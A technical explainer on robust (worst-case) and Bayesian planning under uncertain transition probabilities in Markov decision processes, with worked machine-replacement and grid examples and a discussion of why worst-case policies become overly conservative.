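# Worst-case and Bayesian treatment of uncertain parameters in sequential decisions

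## Acting over time with an estimated model

Sequential decision making means choosing actions over many steps, where each action affects both the immediate payoff and the situation for the next choice. Examples include stock control, medical treatment and robot steering. These decisions are usually based on a mathematical model whose parameters, such as the chance that a machine survives another day, have been estimated from limited data. Robust and Bayesian methods both allow for errors in these estimates. Robust methods look for a plan that performs acceptably under every plausible parameter value, while Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the values and look for a plan that performs well on average.

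### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of that move. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history, but a stationary policy uses only the current state.

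The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The value function $v(s)$ is the same expectation for a start in state $s$. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

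This equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state. When $P$ is known, the best plan therefore doesn't need to remember the past or choose actions at random. A computer can find the solution by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

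A machine earns 1 on each day it runs and survives each night with probability $q$; once broken, it earns nothing. Each morning the owner of a working machine may instead sell it for 17. The Bellman equation for the working state is $v=\max\{17,\;1+\gamma q v\}$, and running the machine until it breaks is worth $1/(1-\gamma q)$. With $\gamma=0.98$, this is 14.5 if $q=0.95$, so the owner should sell, and 20.2 if $q=0.97$, so the owner should keep it.

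### Randomness, unknown parameters and misspecification

Even an owner who knows $q$ exactly cannot predict which night the machine will break. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) calls the resulting spread of outcomes internal variance and distinguishes it from parametric variance, which comes from estimating the model. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) uses the more common names, aleatoric uncertainty for the randomness and epistemic uncertainty for the lack of knowledge. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

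The distinction matters most when one policy runs many times. Mannor and colleagues used records from a mail-order firm that had to decide which customers to send each catalogue. They sorted 1.72 million customers into 64 states by past purchases. Across that many customers, individual luck averages out, but an error in an estimated probability affects every customer's forecast in the same way. The researchers split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each and estimated the model separately on each part. The computed value of the firm's existing policy had a standard deviation of \$0.97 around the full-sample figure of \$28.54.

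The model may also be misspecified. Suppose the machine wears out, so that its chance of breaking rises with age. No constant $q$ describes this machine, and a longer record makes the estimate of $q$ more precise without correcting the model. Both robust and Bayesian methods can have this problem, because both start from a family of candidate models, which may not include the true one.

### Why plug-in policies disappoint

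The simplest way to plan from data is to estimate the transition probabilities by counting, then treat the estimates as true. If the data contain $N(s,a)$ uses of action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ of them led to $s'$, the estimate is $\hat P(s,a,s')=N(s,a,s')/N(s,a)$. The policy that is optimal under $\hat P$ is called the plug-in policy. Control engineers call this approach certainty equivalence.

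Small errors in $\hat P$ can turn into large errors in value, because the model applies them again at every step. If the true $q$ is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.97, the machine's estimated running value is 40% too high. The general statement goes by the name of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. For a fixed policy, as the proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows, the gap between true and predicted value is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the trajectories of the real system. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, and let known rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. No value exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so each one-step error is at most $\varepsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$,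 and summing over time gives

$$\big|V^{\pi}_{P}-V^{\pi}_{\hat P}\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.98$, $R_{\max}=1$ and an error of one percentage point, the bound is 24.5, on a scale that ends at 50.

That figure is somewhat too pessimistic. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) showed that the usual recursion overstates how probability errors compound. The two models can be run side by side so that they stay in the same state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each step. The probability that they have diverged after $t$ steps is then at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which never exceeds one. Using this probability replaces one factor $1-\gamma$ in the denominator with $1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$ and lowers the bound to about 16.4. That is still a third of the scale, but the bound assumes the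 worst arrangement of errors, and real errors often do less damage. In the catalogue data, the spread for the existing policy was about 3.4% of its value.

So far the policy has stayed fixed. Choosing the policy with the same estimates used to evaluate it adds an upward bias to its estimated value. Mannor and colleagues show this in the simplest case, with one state and two actions that both have a true mean reward of zero. The planner estimates each reward from data and takes the action that looks better. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is positive on average, so the planner expects a gain that does not exist. In an illustration by Smith and Winkler, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, the expected disappointment is 0.85 with three such options and estimation errors of standard deviation 1. In an MDP, the Bellman equation takes a maximum in every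 state and passes it back to earlier states. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an example in which one move ends the episode with a reward of 0 and another leads to a state with many actions, each worth $-0.1$ on average with a standard deviation of 1. Some of the many noisy estimates will look good by luck, so the planner chooses the move that leads to the worse state.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects. Write $\pi^*$ for the truly best policy, $\hat\pi$ for the plug-in policy, $V$ for true values and $\hat V$ for values in the estimated model. Because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the estimated model,

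$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The bracket with $\pi^*$ is an ordinary estimation error, since the best policy does not depend on the data. The bracket with $\hat\pi$ is much harder to bound, because $\hat\pi$ was chosen using the same data that produced the errors.

An inflated forecast can still lead to a good decision. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) attributes the harm to model errors that reverse the ranking of policies. For example, an owner who believes $q=0.97$ when it is 0.95 turns down an offer of 17 for a machine worth 14.5. If the offer had been 10, refusing it would have been correct, and the same mistaken belief would have cost the owner nothing.

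Both effects appear in the catalogue data. The forecast for a policy optimised on 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, was too high by about 6.3% of the best achievable value of \$33.59. That error was roughly \$2, while the largest possible gain over the firm's existing policy was about \$5. With a fifth of the data, the forecast was 1.6% too high and the policy fell 0.9% short of the best one. Testing the policy on data held back from the optimisation corrects the forecast but does not improve the policy. Mannor and colleagues doubted that any general remedy for the policy's shortfall exists while the data are incomplete.

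Held-out data also fail to correct the forecast when the model family is wrong, because the same wrong assumption is applied to both halves of the data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers from the past decade of the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two used a fitted model to compute the gain. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a world where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range published for real programmes. The real programmes may still have produced gains, and one of the groups concerned has since estimated gains without relying on a model, but readers could not have told from the original figures whether a policy worked.

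An agent that re-estimates the model after every step and switches to the policy that is optimal for the new estimate may not correct the model's errors either. As *Optimistic World Models* (2026) recounts, researchers have known since the 1970s that this loop can settle on a wrong model that correctly predicts everything that happens under the resulting policy. For example, the owner who sells the machine never observes how long it would have run.

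### Two criteria

Grand-Clément starts from the worry that a policy that performs well for $\hat P$ may perform badly for transition probabilities close by. The robust answer is to collect the plausible models in an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, for instance all those whose entries lie within some margin of $\hat P$, and to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The solution is the policy with the best worst-case performance over a set of possible models. The models in the set have no probabilities attached. Under extra assumptions on the set, a robust version of the Bellman equation solves the problem.

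The Bayesian answer puts a probability distribution $\mu(P\mid D)$ on the models, given the data $D$, and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\int R(\pi,P)\,\mu(dP\mid D).$$

Both criteria average over the internal randomness, because $R$ is already an expectation. They differ only in how they treat uncertainty about $P$.

### Prior and posterior as counts

The distribution $\mu$ is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. To compute it, the planner starts with a prior, which describes the planner's beliefs about the parameters before seeing any data, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under each parameter value, and rescales the result to sum to one.

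For transition probabilities the usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, for which Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, give the formulas. Over the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$ of the $m$ possible next states, its density is proportional to $\prod_j p_j^{\alpha_j-1}$, with positive parameters $\alpha_j$. After $N_j$ observed moves to state $j$ the posterior is again Dirichlet, with parameters $\alpha_j+N_j$, and its mean is

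$$\mathbb{E}[p_j\mid D]=\frac{\alpha_j+N_j}{\sum_k(\alpha_k+N_k)}.$$

The $\alpha_j$ therefore act like counts of imaginary transitions added to the observed ones. As they shrink to zero, the posterior mean approaches the plug-in estimate.

Suppose the machine has run for twenty nights without a breakdown. The plug-in estimate is $q=1$, which gives the machine a value of 50. A prior with one imaginary survival and one imaginary breakdown gives a posterior with parameters 21 and 1 and a mean of 0.955. With $q$ equal to this mean, the machine is worth 15.5, which is less than the sale price of 17. Averaging the value $1/(1-\gamma q)$ over the whole posterior gives 21.8, which is more than the sale price.

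The last two figures differ because value is not linear in $q$, and the few very durable machines among the possibilities are worth a great deal. Planning with the posterior mean is therefore not the same as maximising the posterior average of value. Planning with the mean model amounts to treating ignorance about $q$ as fresh randomness every night. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) gives an extreme example in which every candidate model is deterministic but their average is random.

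### Confidence regions and credible regions

A robust planner can take its uncertainty set from either of two similar-looking kinds of statistical region. One is a confidence region, which treats the parameter as fixed and the data as random. After twenty survivals in twenty nights, a standard 95% confidence region contains every $q$ that gives such a run a probability of at least 5%, so $q^{20}\ge 0.05$, or $q\ge 0.861$. The 95% means that over many repeated records, regions built this way contain the true $q$ at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that $q$ lies in this particular interval.

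A credible region treats the data as fixed and the parameter as random. Under the posterior above, the probability that $q$ lies below a number $x$ is $x^{21}$, so $q$ exceeds 0.867 with probability 95%. Unlike the confidence region, this gives a probability for $q$ itself, but that probability holds only for someone who accepts the prior.

In this example, the choice between a confidence region and a credible region hardly matters. The machine is worth 6.4 under the worst model in the confidence region and 6.7 under the worst model in the credible region, and an owner who plans for the worst case sells at 17 either way. But with many unknown parameters and little data, the two regions can lead to quite different plans.

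### A ten-round example

An agent chooses between a safe action and a risky action in each of ten rounds, without discounting. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the risky action gives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The agent knows that $p$ is fixed at either 0.2 or 0.9, but not which. The chance involved in each risky reward is internal randomness, and the agent's uncertainty about $p$ is parameter uncertainty. The model would be misspecified if $p$ were actually 0.5 or changed between rounds.

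Consider only the two plans that never change course:

| Plan | Expected total if $p=0.2$ | Expected total if $p=0.9$ | Worst case | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always risky | 2 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |

The safe plan has the better worst case, 5 against 2, but the risky plan has the better average under equal prior weights, 5.5 against 5. If $w$ is the prior weight on $p=0.9$, the risky plan earns $2+7w$ on average, which is more than 5 when $w$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. An agent who put only 40% on the good case would choose the safe plan under either criterion. Neither plan lets the agent try the risky action once and react to what happens.

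## Planning for the worst model in a set

The max–min problem describes a game between two players. The agent picks a policy $\pi$, and then an imaginary adversary, which some papers call nature, picks transition probabilities $P$ from the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ to minimize the agent's expected return. The agent's policy may react to everything that has happened so far, but in the basic version of the game the adversary picks $P$ only once, at the start.

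Grand-Clément traces this model, the robust MDP, to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most current work builds on three later papers. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) summarises their results. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed that a version of the Bellman equation solves the problem if the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended this to sets in which the adversary can choose separately for each state but not for each action.

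### Two kinds of rectangularity

Write $\mathcal P_{sa}$ for the set of distributions over next states that the adversary may use for action $a$ in state $s$. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{sa},$$

which means that the adversary can combine any member of one $\mathcal P_{sa}$ with any members of the others. It is s-rectangular if $\mathcal P=\prod_{s}\mathcal P_{s}$, where each member of $\mathcal P_s$ lists the distributions for all the actions in state $s$ together. The choice in one state then puts no limit on the choice in another, but within a state the choice for one action may limit the choice for the rest. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

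Suppose the machine's owner can run it at normal or high speed and is unsure of the breakdown probability at each. If the two probabilities can vary independently, the set of possible models is sa-rectangular. If both depend on the unknown quality of one bearing, the set is only s-rectangular. If the same bearing also affects breakdowns in a second state, when the machine is worn, the set is not rectangular, and the methods below do not solve the problem exactly.

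### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity helps because it makes the adversary's problem look like the agent's. A stationary policy is a separate choice of action in each state, and a member of a rectangular set is a separate choice of probabilities in each state. Once the agent has fixed a stationary policy, the adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP. Its "actions" in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal P_s$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The worst-case value of the policy satisfies the Bellman equation of that MDP, with a minimum over $\mathcal P_s$ where the ordinary equation has a maximum over actions. If the agent also chooses the best policy, the result is the robust Bellman equation:

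$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

For an sa-rectangular set the adversary can minimise for each action on its own, and the equation becomes

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

The right-hand side is a contraction, for much the same reason as in the ordinary case. Take two guesses $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed policy and fixed probabilities, the right-hand side averages the guess over next states and multiplies by $\gamma$, so the two results differ by at most $\gamma d$. If two functions differ by at most $\gamma d$ everywhere, so do their minima and their maxima. Taking the minimum over models and the maximum over policies therefore keeps the difference within $\gamma d$, so the equation has exactly one solution.

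This argument doesn't use rectangularity, so the equation has one solution for any closed set. If the set is also rectangular, that solution equals the worst-case return of an actual policy against an actual member of the set.

Robust value iteration finds the solution by repetition. For an sa-rectangular set it runs as follows:

1. Start from any guess, for example $v=0$ in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal P_{sa}$ that gives the lowest expected reward plus discounted value, and record that lowest number.
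3. Set the new $v(s)$ to the largest of the recorded numbers in state $s$.
4. If some entry of $v$ changed by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise stop, and in each state choose the action with the largest number.

When the procedure stops, every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value. With $\gamma=0.98$, a largest first change of 17 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, Grand-Clément's bound is 453 sweeps through the states. The guarantee for the policy is weaker, because values that are wrong by $\varepsilon$ can produce a policy that falls short of the best by up to $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, here 9.8. Setting $\varepsilon=0.001$ guarantees a policy within 0.1 of the best but raises the bound to 683 sweeps.

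### When the agent should randomise

With an sa-rectangular set, an optimal policy can always take the same action in the same state. The worst distribution for an action does not depend on how often the agent takes that action, so the value of a random mixture of actions is the weighted average of their separate worst-case values. That average cannot exceed the largest of those values.

This argument fails for an s-rectangular set because the adversary may be unable to make every action bad at once. An example from Grand-Clément amounts to a choice between two exits. At each step the agent tries one exit, and it leaves as soon as one opens. The first exit opens with probability $p$ and gives a reward of 1, the second opens with probability $1-p$ and gives a reward of 2, and $p$ may be anything from 0 to 1. The discount factor is ½. If the agent always tries the same exit, the adversary can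 keep that exit closed, so the worst-case return is 0. If the agent instead tries the first exit with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73, and otherwise the second, it guarantees an expected return of about 0.85. No policy can guarantee more, because when $p$ is also $\sqrt3-1$, both exits give this same expected return. If the two opening probabilities could vary independently, the set would be sa-rectangular, the adversary could keep both exits closed, and randomising would gain nothing.

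The best worst-case policy needs no memory here only because the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If $p$ can only be 0 or 1, an agent that tries the first exit and then the second gets either 1 at once or 2 one step later, which is also worth 1 after discounting. Memory then raises the guarantee from 0.85 to 1, because the agent learns $p$ from one failed attempt. For sa-rectangular sets, a stationary deterministic policy is optimal whether or not the set is convex.

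### The worst distribution within an L1 distance

Step 2 of value iteration contains a minimisation, and how hard it is depends on the shape of $\mathcal P_{sa}$. A common choice is all distributions within L1 distance $\beta$ of the estimate:

$$\mathcal P_{sa}=\Big\{p:\;\sum_{s'}\big|p(s')-\hat P(s,a,s')\big|\le\beta\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ ranges over probability distributions, and $\beta$ can be smaller for actions with more data. Any probability that the adversary adds to one next state must come from another, and the L1 distance counts both changes, so the adversary can move at most $\beta/2$. Each unit moved lowers the expectation by the difference in value between the two states, so the adversary moves probability from the best next state to the worst. If the best state has no probability left, the adversary continues with the second best.

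Suppose the machine can be in good order, worn or broken tomorrow. The current values of these conditions are 24, 17 and 0, and the estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta=0.3$ the adversary moves 0.15 from good to broken:

| | Good (24) | Worn (17) | Broken (0) | Expected value | Keeping: $1+0.98\times$ expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 19.5 | 20.1 |
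| Worst case | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 15.9 | 16.6 |

The owner can still sell for 17. The update under the estimate is $\max\{17,\,20.1\}$, so the owner keeps the machine. The robust update is $\max\{17,\,16.6\}$, so the owner sells.

The expected value fell by 3.6, which is $\beta$ times half the gap between the best and worst values. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this product as a penalty instead of solving the minimisation. The penalty does not enforce the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative. If the estimate were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the adversary could take only 0.1 from the good state and would take the other 0.05 from the worn state, so the true drop would be 3.25. The penalty would still be 3.6, which corresponds to a probability of −0.05 for the good state. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that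 their sets contain such impossible models and that the resulting policies can be more cautious than necessary.

Their formula for s-rectangular sets also shows how much randomising can help. If all the actions in a state share one budget $\beta$, the adversary uses it on the action the agent takes most often, and the penalty is multiplied by that action's probability. In the example, splitting evenly between two equally good actions halves the penalty from 3.6 to 1.8.

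### The guarantee and its cost

If the set contains the true transition probabilities, the policy's true expected return is at least its worst-case return, because the worst case is the minimum over all models in the set. Plug-in forecasts, by contrast, tend to be too high. If the set is a 95% confidence region, the bound holds in at least 95% of repeated datasets.

However, the region has to contain all the true distributions at once. A model with 64 states and two actions has 128 distributions, one for each state-action pair. If each has a separate 95% region and the regions miss independently, all 128 regions contain their true distributions only about 0.1% of the time. To ensure 95% coverage overall, the planner can reduce each region's chance of missing to 0.05/128, or about 0.04%, which makes every region larger. The next section discusses how much return the planner loses by being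 this cautious.

Robust planning need not take much longer than ordinary planning. An ordinary sweep over $S$ states and $A$ actions takes on the order of $S^2A$ operations, because each update sums over $S$ next states. L1 sets also require ranking the next states. If rewards do not depend on the next state, one sort per sweep is enough, because every update uses the same ranking. Otherwise each state-action pair needs its own sort, which multiplies the work by roughly $\log S$. The number of sweeps depends on $\gamma$ in the same way as in ordinary planning.

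Less convenient sets require more computation. Kumar and colleagues compare the computation needed for one update in policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. Their penalty keeps this on the order of $S^2A$, up to a factor for the desired precision. A general convex solver needs on the order of $S^4A$ for sa-rectangular sets and $S^4A^3$ for s-rectangular ones. With 64 states, $S^4A$ is 4,096 times as large as $S^2A$.

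### Planning from samples

Value iteration visits every state, which is impossible when there are too many to list. Sparse Sampling, a method that Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 2002, plans only for the current state. It draws $C$ possible next states for each action from a simulator and repeats this from each of those states to a fixed depth $H$. It then averages the results back up the tree.

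*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi et al., 2025) replaces this average with a worst case. It measures error by total variation, half the L1 distance, so the radius $\rho$ is the share of probability that the adversary can move. It also assumes a failure state worth 0, to which the adversary can always move probability. The robust update then sorts the $C$ sampled values, counts the top share $\rho$ as zero, and averages all $C$. With 50 samples and $\rho=0.2$, the ten highest values count as zero.

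Sorting changes the amount of computation from $(AC)^H$ to $(AC\log C)^H$. Both grow exponentially with the depth $H$ but don't depend on the number of states. Shazman and colleagues prove that, with enough samples and depth, the policy comes within any chosen error of the best worst-case value. For $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.3, though, their formula gives a depth of 230.

Their experiments looked only a few steps ahead, so the guarantee does not cover them. In the first, an agent crossed an 8×8 grid of slippery ice with holes in it, planning three steps ahead. Next to the holes, the planner's model overstated the chance of moving in the intended direction by $\rho$. The average discounted returns over 1,000 runs were:

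| Model error $\rho$ | Robust planner | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

An ordinary planner with the true model scored 0.249. The standard errors were around 0.01, so the difference at $\rho=0.1$ could be due to chance, but the other differences are clear. The test suited the robust planner because it was given the location and size of the model's errors, which always made the dangerous cells look safer than they were. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, the ordinary planner did better when the unmodelled noise was small and the robust planner did better when it was large.

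### Parameters that change over time

So far the adversary has picked $P$ once. It could instead pick a new member of $\mathcal P$ at every step, after seeing the current state. This gives it more freedom, but the value of the game is the same when $\mathcal P$ is convex and rectangular.

Let $v^*$ be the solution of the robust Bellman equation. The robust policy earns at least $v^*$ even against an adversary that keeps changing the probabilities, because at each step the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state is at least the value of the current state. The set also contains a fixed model ($p=0.73$ in the exit example) under which no policy earns more than $v^*$. The most the agent can guarantee is therefore $v^*$, whether the adversary must choose one fixed model or can keep changing it.

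Both conditions matter. Suppose $p$ can only be 0 or 1. If $p$ is fixed, an agent that alternates between exits is guaranteed 1, but an adversary that can switch $p$ at each step can close whichever exit the agent tries next, and the best guarantee falls back to 0.85. Grand-Clément shows the role of rectangularity with a two-state system that has no choices and gives a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. The chance that the next state is the first one is unknown, but it is the same from both states. An adversary that can vary this chance can make the system switch at every step, for a return of 0. If the chance is fixed and $\gamma=0.9$, the return is never below about 5. If the set were rectangular, a single fixed model could send each state to the other, and the worst-case return would be 0 in both games.

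It also matters whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing. Seeing it gives the adversary no advantage when the set is sa-rectangular, but can give it a large one when the set is s-rectangular, because it can close whichever exit the agent is trying.

Because of the equality, the robust guarantee also covers cases such as the machine that wears out. As long as $q$ never drops below 0.861, the worst value in the earlier confidence region, running that machine is worth at least 6.4. The equality also means that the agent cannot raise its guarantee by learning. The agent plans as if the probabilities could change tomorrow, so a thousand quiet nights do not alter its policy unless someone uses that data to build a smaller set.

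## Why worst-case plans are often too cautious

A robust policy gives up some return whenever the real system is better than the worst model in the uncertainty set. Part of that loss is necessary to guarantee performance under the worst model. The rest comes from the way planners usually build the set. It may include combinations of parameters that cannot occur, it is often wider than the data justify, and it gives remote possibilities the same weight as likely ones. A robust agent may also avoid actions whose results would shrink the set.

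### Bad cases that cannot happen together

A trip has two legs. The first succeeds with probability $q$ and the second with probability $1-q$, perhaps because a wind that helps on the way out hinders on the way back. Each success earns a reward of 1, and the traveller knows only that $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected total reward is $q+(1-q)=1$ for every $q$, so not knowing $q$ doesn't affect the trip's expected value.

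Each leg is a separate state, so a rectangular set lets the adversary choose the two success probabilities separately. The adversary sets both to 0.2, which gives the trip a worst-case value of 0.4. If staying home has a certain value of 0.7, the robust traveller stays home and gets 0.3 less than the trip is worth, whatever $q$ is. This caution gives no protection, because the trip is worth more than 0.7 under every model that could be true.

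*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) compares a worst-case planner to a chess player who prepares for the worst case in every position separately, although some of those positions could never arise in the same game.

Rectangularity can also lower the guarantee itself. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent acts once, from one of two equally likely starting states, and both states depend on the same unknown $p$ between 0 and 1. In the first state, the best action earns $1-p$ on average. In the second, the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble worth $2p-1$ on average. A rectangular adversary can choose $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second, so the agent refuses the gamble and can guarantee only 0. If $p$ must be the same in both states, $p=1$ still reduces the first state's reward to 0, but it makes the gamble worth 1. An agent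 that gambles half the time in the second state then earns 0.25 on average for every $p$.

The loss depends on whether the shared parameter has different worst-case values in different states. If a bad bearing makes a machine more likely to break both when it is new and when it is worn, the same bearing is the worst case in both states, so a rectangular set adds no extra caution. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that researchers proposed s-rectangular sets partly because sa-rectangular ones can produce overly conservative policies. An s-rectangular set would not help the traveller, though, because $q$ links two different states. Sets that preserve such links exist, but planning with them is usually much harder.

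### Sets wider than the data require

Planners often take the size of the set from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws is likely to fall from its expected value. For L1 sets, which the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) calls the most common of those based on a norm, the usual radius is

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}.$$

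Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the number of samples for the state-action pair, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the set does not contain the true parameters.

The factor $2^S$ is the number of possible groups of next states. It appears because the L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one group. For one group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of $\beta/2$ or more to $e^{-n\beta^2/2}$. The union bound adds these probabilities over all groups and all $SA$ state-action pairs, as if no two errors ever occurred together. Setting the sum $SA\,2^S e^{-n\beta^2/2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\beta$ gives the radius.

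With 50 states, 4 actions, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 samples per state-action pair, the radius is about 0.93 out of a possible 2. The adversary can then move 46% of the probability from the best next state to the worst. For the machine that might be good, worn or broken tomorrow, this radius would cut the expected value from 19.5 to 8.4. Reducing the radius to the 0.3 used in that example would take about 950 samples per pair, or 190,000 in total. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) points out that the total grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Each pair needs samples in proportion to $S$, and the number of pairs also grows with $S$.

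Much of this width protects against errors that would not affect the plan. An L1 region guards against errors for every possible value function, but the planner uses only one. If the planner knew in advance how the next states rank by value, only the $S$ groups of highest-ranked states would matter, and the radius in the example would fall to 0.49. If it knew the values too, Hoeffding's inequality would allow for an error of only 20% of the gap in value between the best and worst next state, instead of 46%. In practice the values come from the same data as the probabilities, so a planner cannot simply use the smaller numbers. Sets built from a posterior can recover some of the difference.

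Even with two possible next states, the inequality is loose. The L1 radius then reduces to Hoeffding's interval for a single probability, which, as *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) notes, is never tighter than the exact interval. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every true probability, including those near one half, where the results vary most. After twenty survivals in twenty nights, the exact one-sided 95% region for the machine was $q\ge0.861$. Hoeffding's inequality gives $q\ge0.726$ from the same record, which lowers the machine's worst-case value from 6.4 to 3.5.

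Petrik and Russell measured this excess caution in simulations. For one decision with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5, they generated 200 datasets of each size and computed lower bounds on the return with 95% confidence. A bound exactly as cautious as requested would be too high in about 5% of datasets, but the bounds from concentration inequalities were never too high. In two complete MDPs, no robust method in the comparison ever overstated the return, even with the tighter sets that Petrik and Russell designed. One likely reason is that estimation errors in different states partly cancel, while a worst-case calculation adds them up.

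### Possible but unlikely cases

An uncertainty set lists the possible models but not how likely each one is. In the ten-round example, an agent who is 99% sure that the risky action succeeds with probability 0.9 expects 8.9 from always taking it. The worst case is still 2, so a robust agent choosing between the two fixed plans takes the safe 5, just as it would if both values of $p$ were equally likely. The agent can use its 99% confidence only by dropping the bad value from the set, which means ignoring that value entirely.

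Worst-case planning can make an agent too cautious to attempt its task. Derman and colleagues trained a simulated rover to cross a 10×10 grid, where each step toward the goal had a 0.5% chance of ending the episode in failure. For the robust agent's uncertainty set, they drew 15 failure probabilities at random between 0 and 1, so most were far above 0.5%. In 100 test runs at the original 0.5%, the robust agent never failed, but it never reached the goal either, because it avoided moving toward it. A direct route from corner to corner takes 18 moves and would have succeeded about 91% of the time.

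Worst-case plans become even more cautious when the worst case requires many unlikely events to coincide. Suppose that demand at a shop has a 5% chance of departing from its usual pattern on each of 100 days, independently of the other days. A bound in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) implies that, with at least 95% probability, no more than 11 days will be unusual. A standard robust planner prepares for all 100 to be unusual. Mannor, Mebel and Xu instead cap the number of unusual days the plan must allow for. In their simulation, a shop with room for 20 items had about ten customers on a normal day and a rush of 20 on occasional random days. With a cap near the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as one computed from the true probability of a rush. A cap of zero, which gives the plug-in policy, and a cap of 100 both earned less.

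### Actions the agent never tries

The radius shrinks as the number of samples $n$ grows, so a rarely used action has a large set. In the 50-state example, the radius is above 2 when $n$ is at most 21, so the set contains every distribution and the robust planner values the action as if it led straight to the worst state. If a familiar action looks better, the agent takes it instead, so $n$ does not grow and the set does not shrink. Exploration algorithms such as UCRL2 build similar sets but plan for the best model in them, which makes unfamiliar actions look attractive.

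A plug-in agent can also get stuck, like the owner who sells the machine and never learns how long it would have run. But a plug-in agent avoids an action only when its estimated value is low, while a robust agent may avoid it just because there is little data. Getting stuck matters only if the agent can still collect data.

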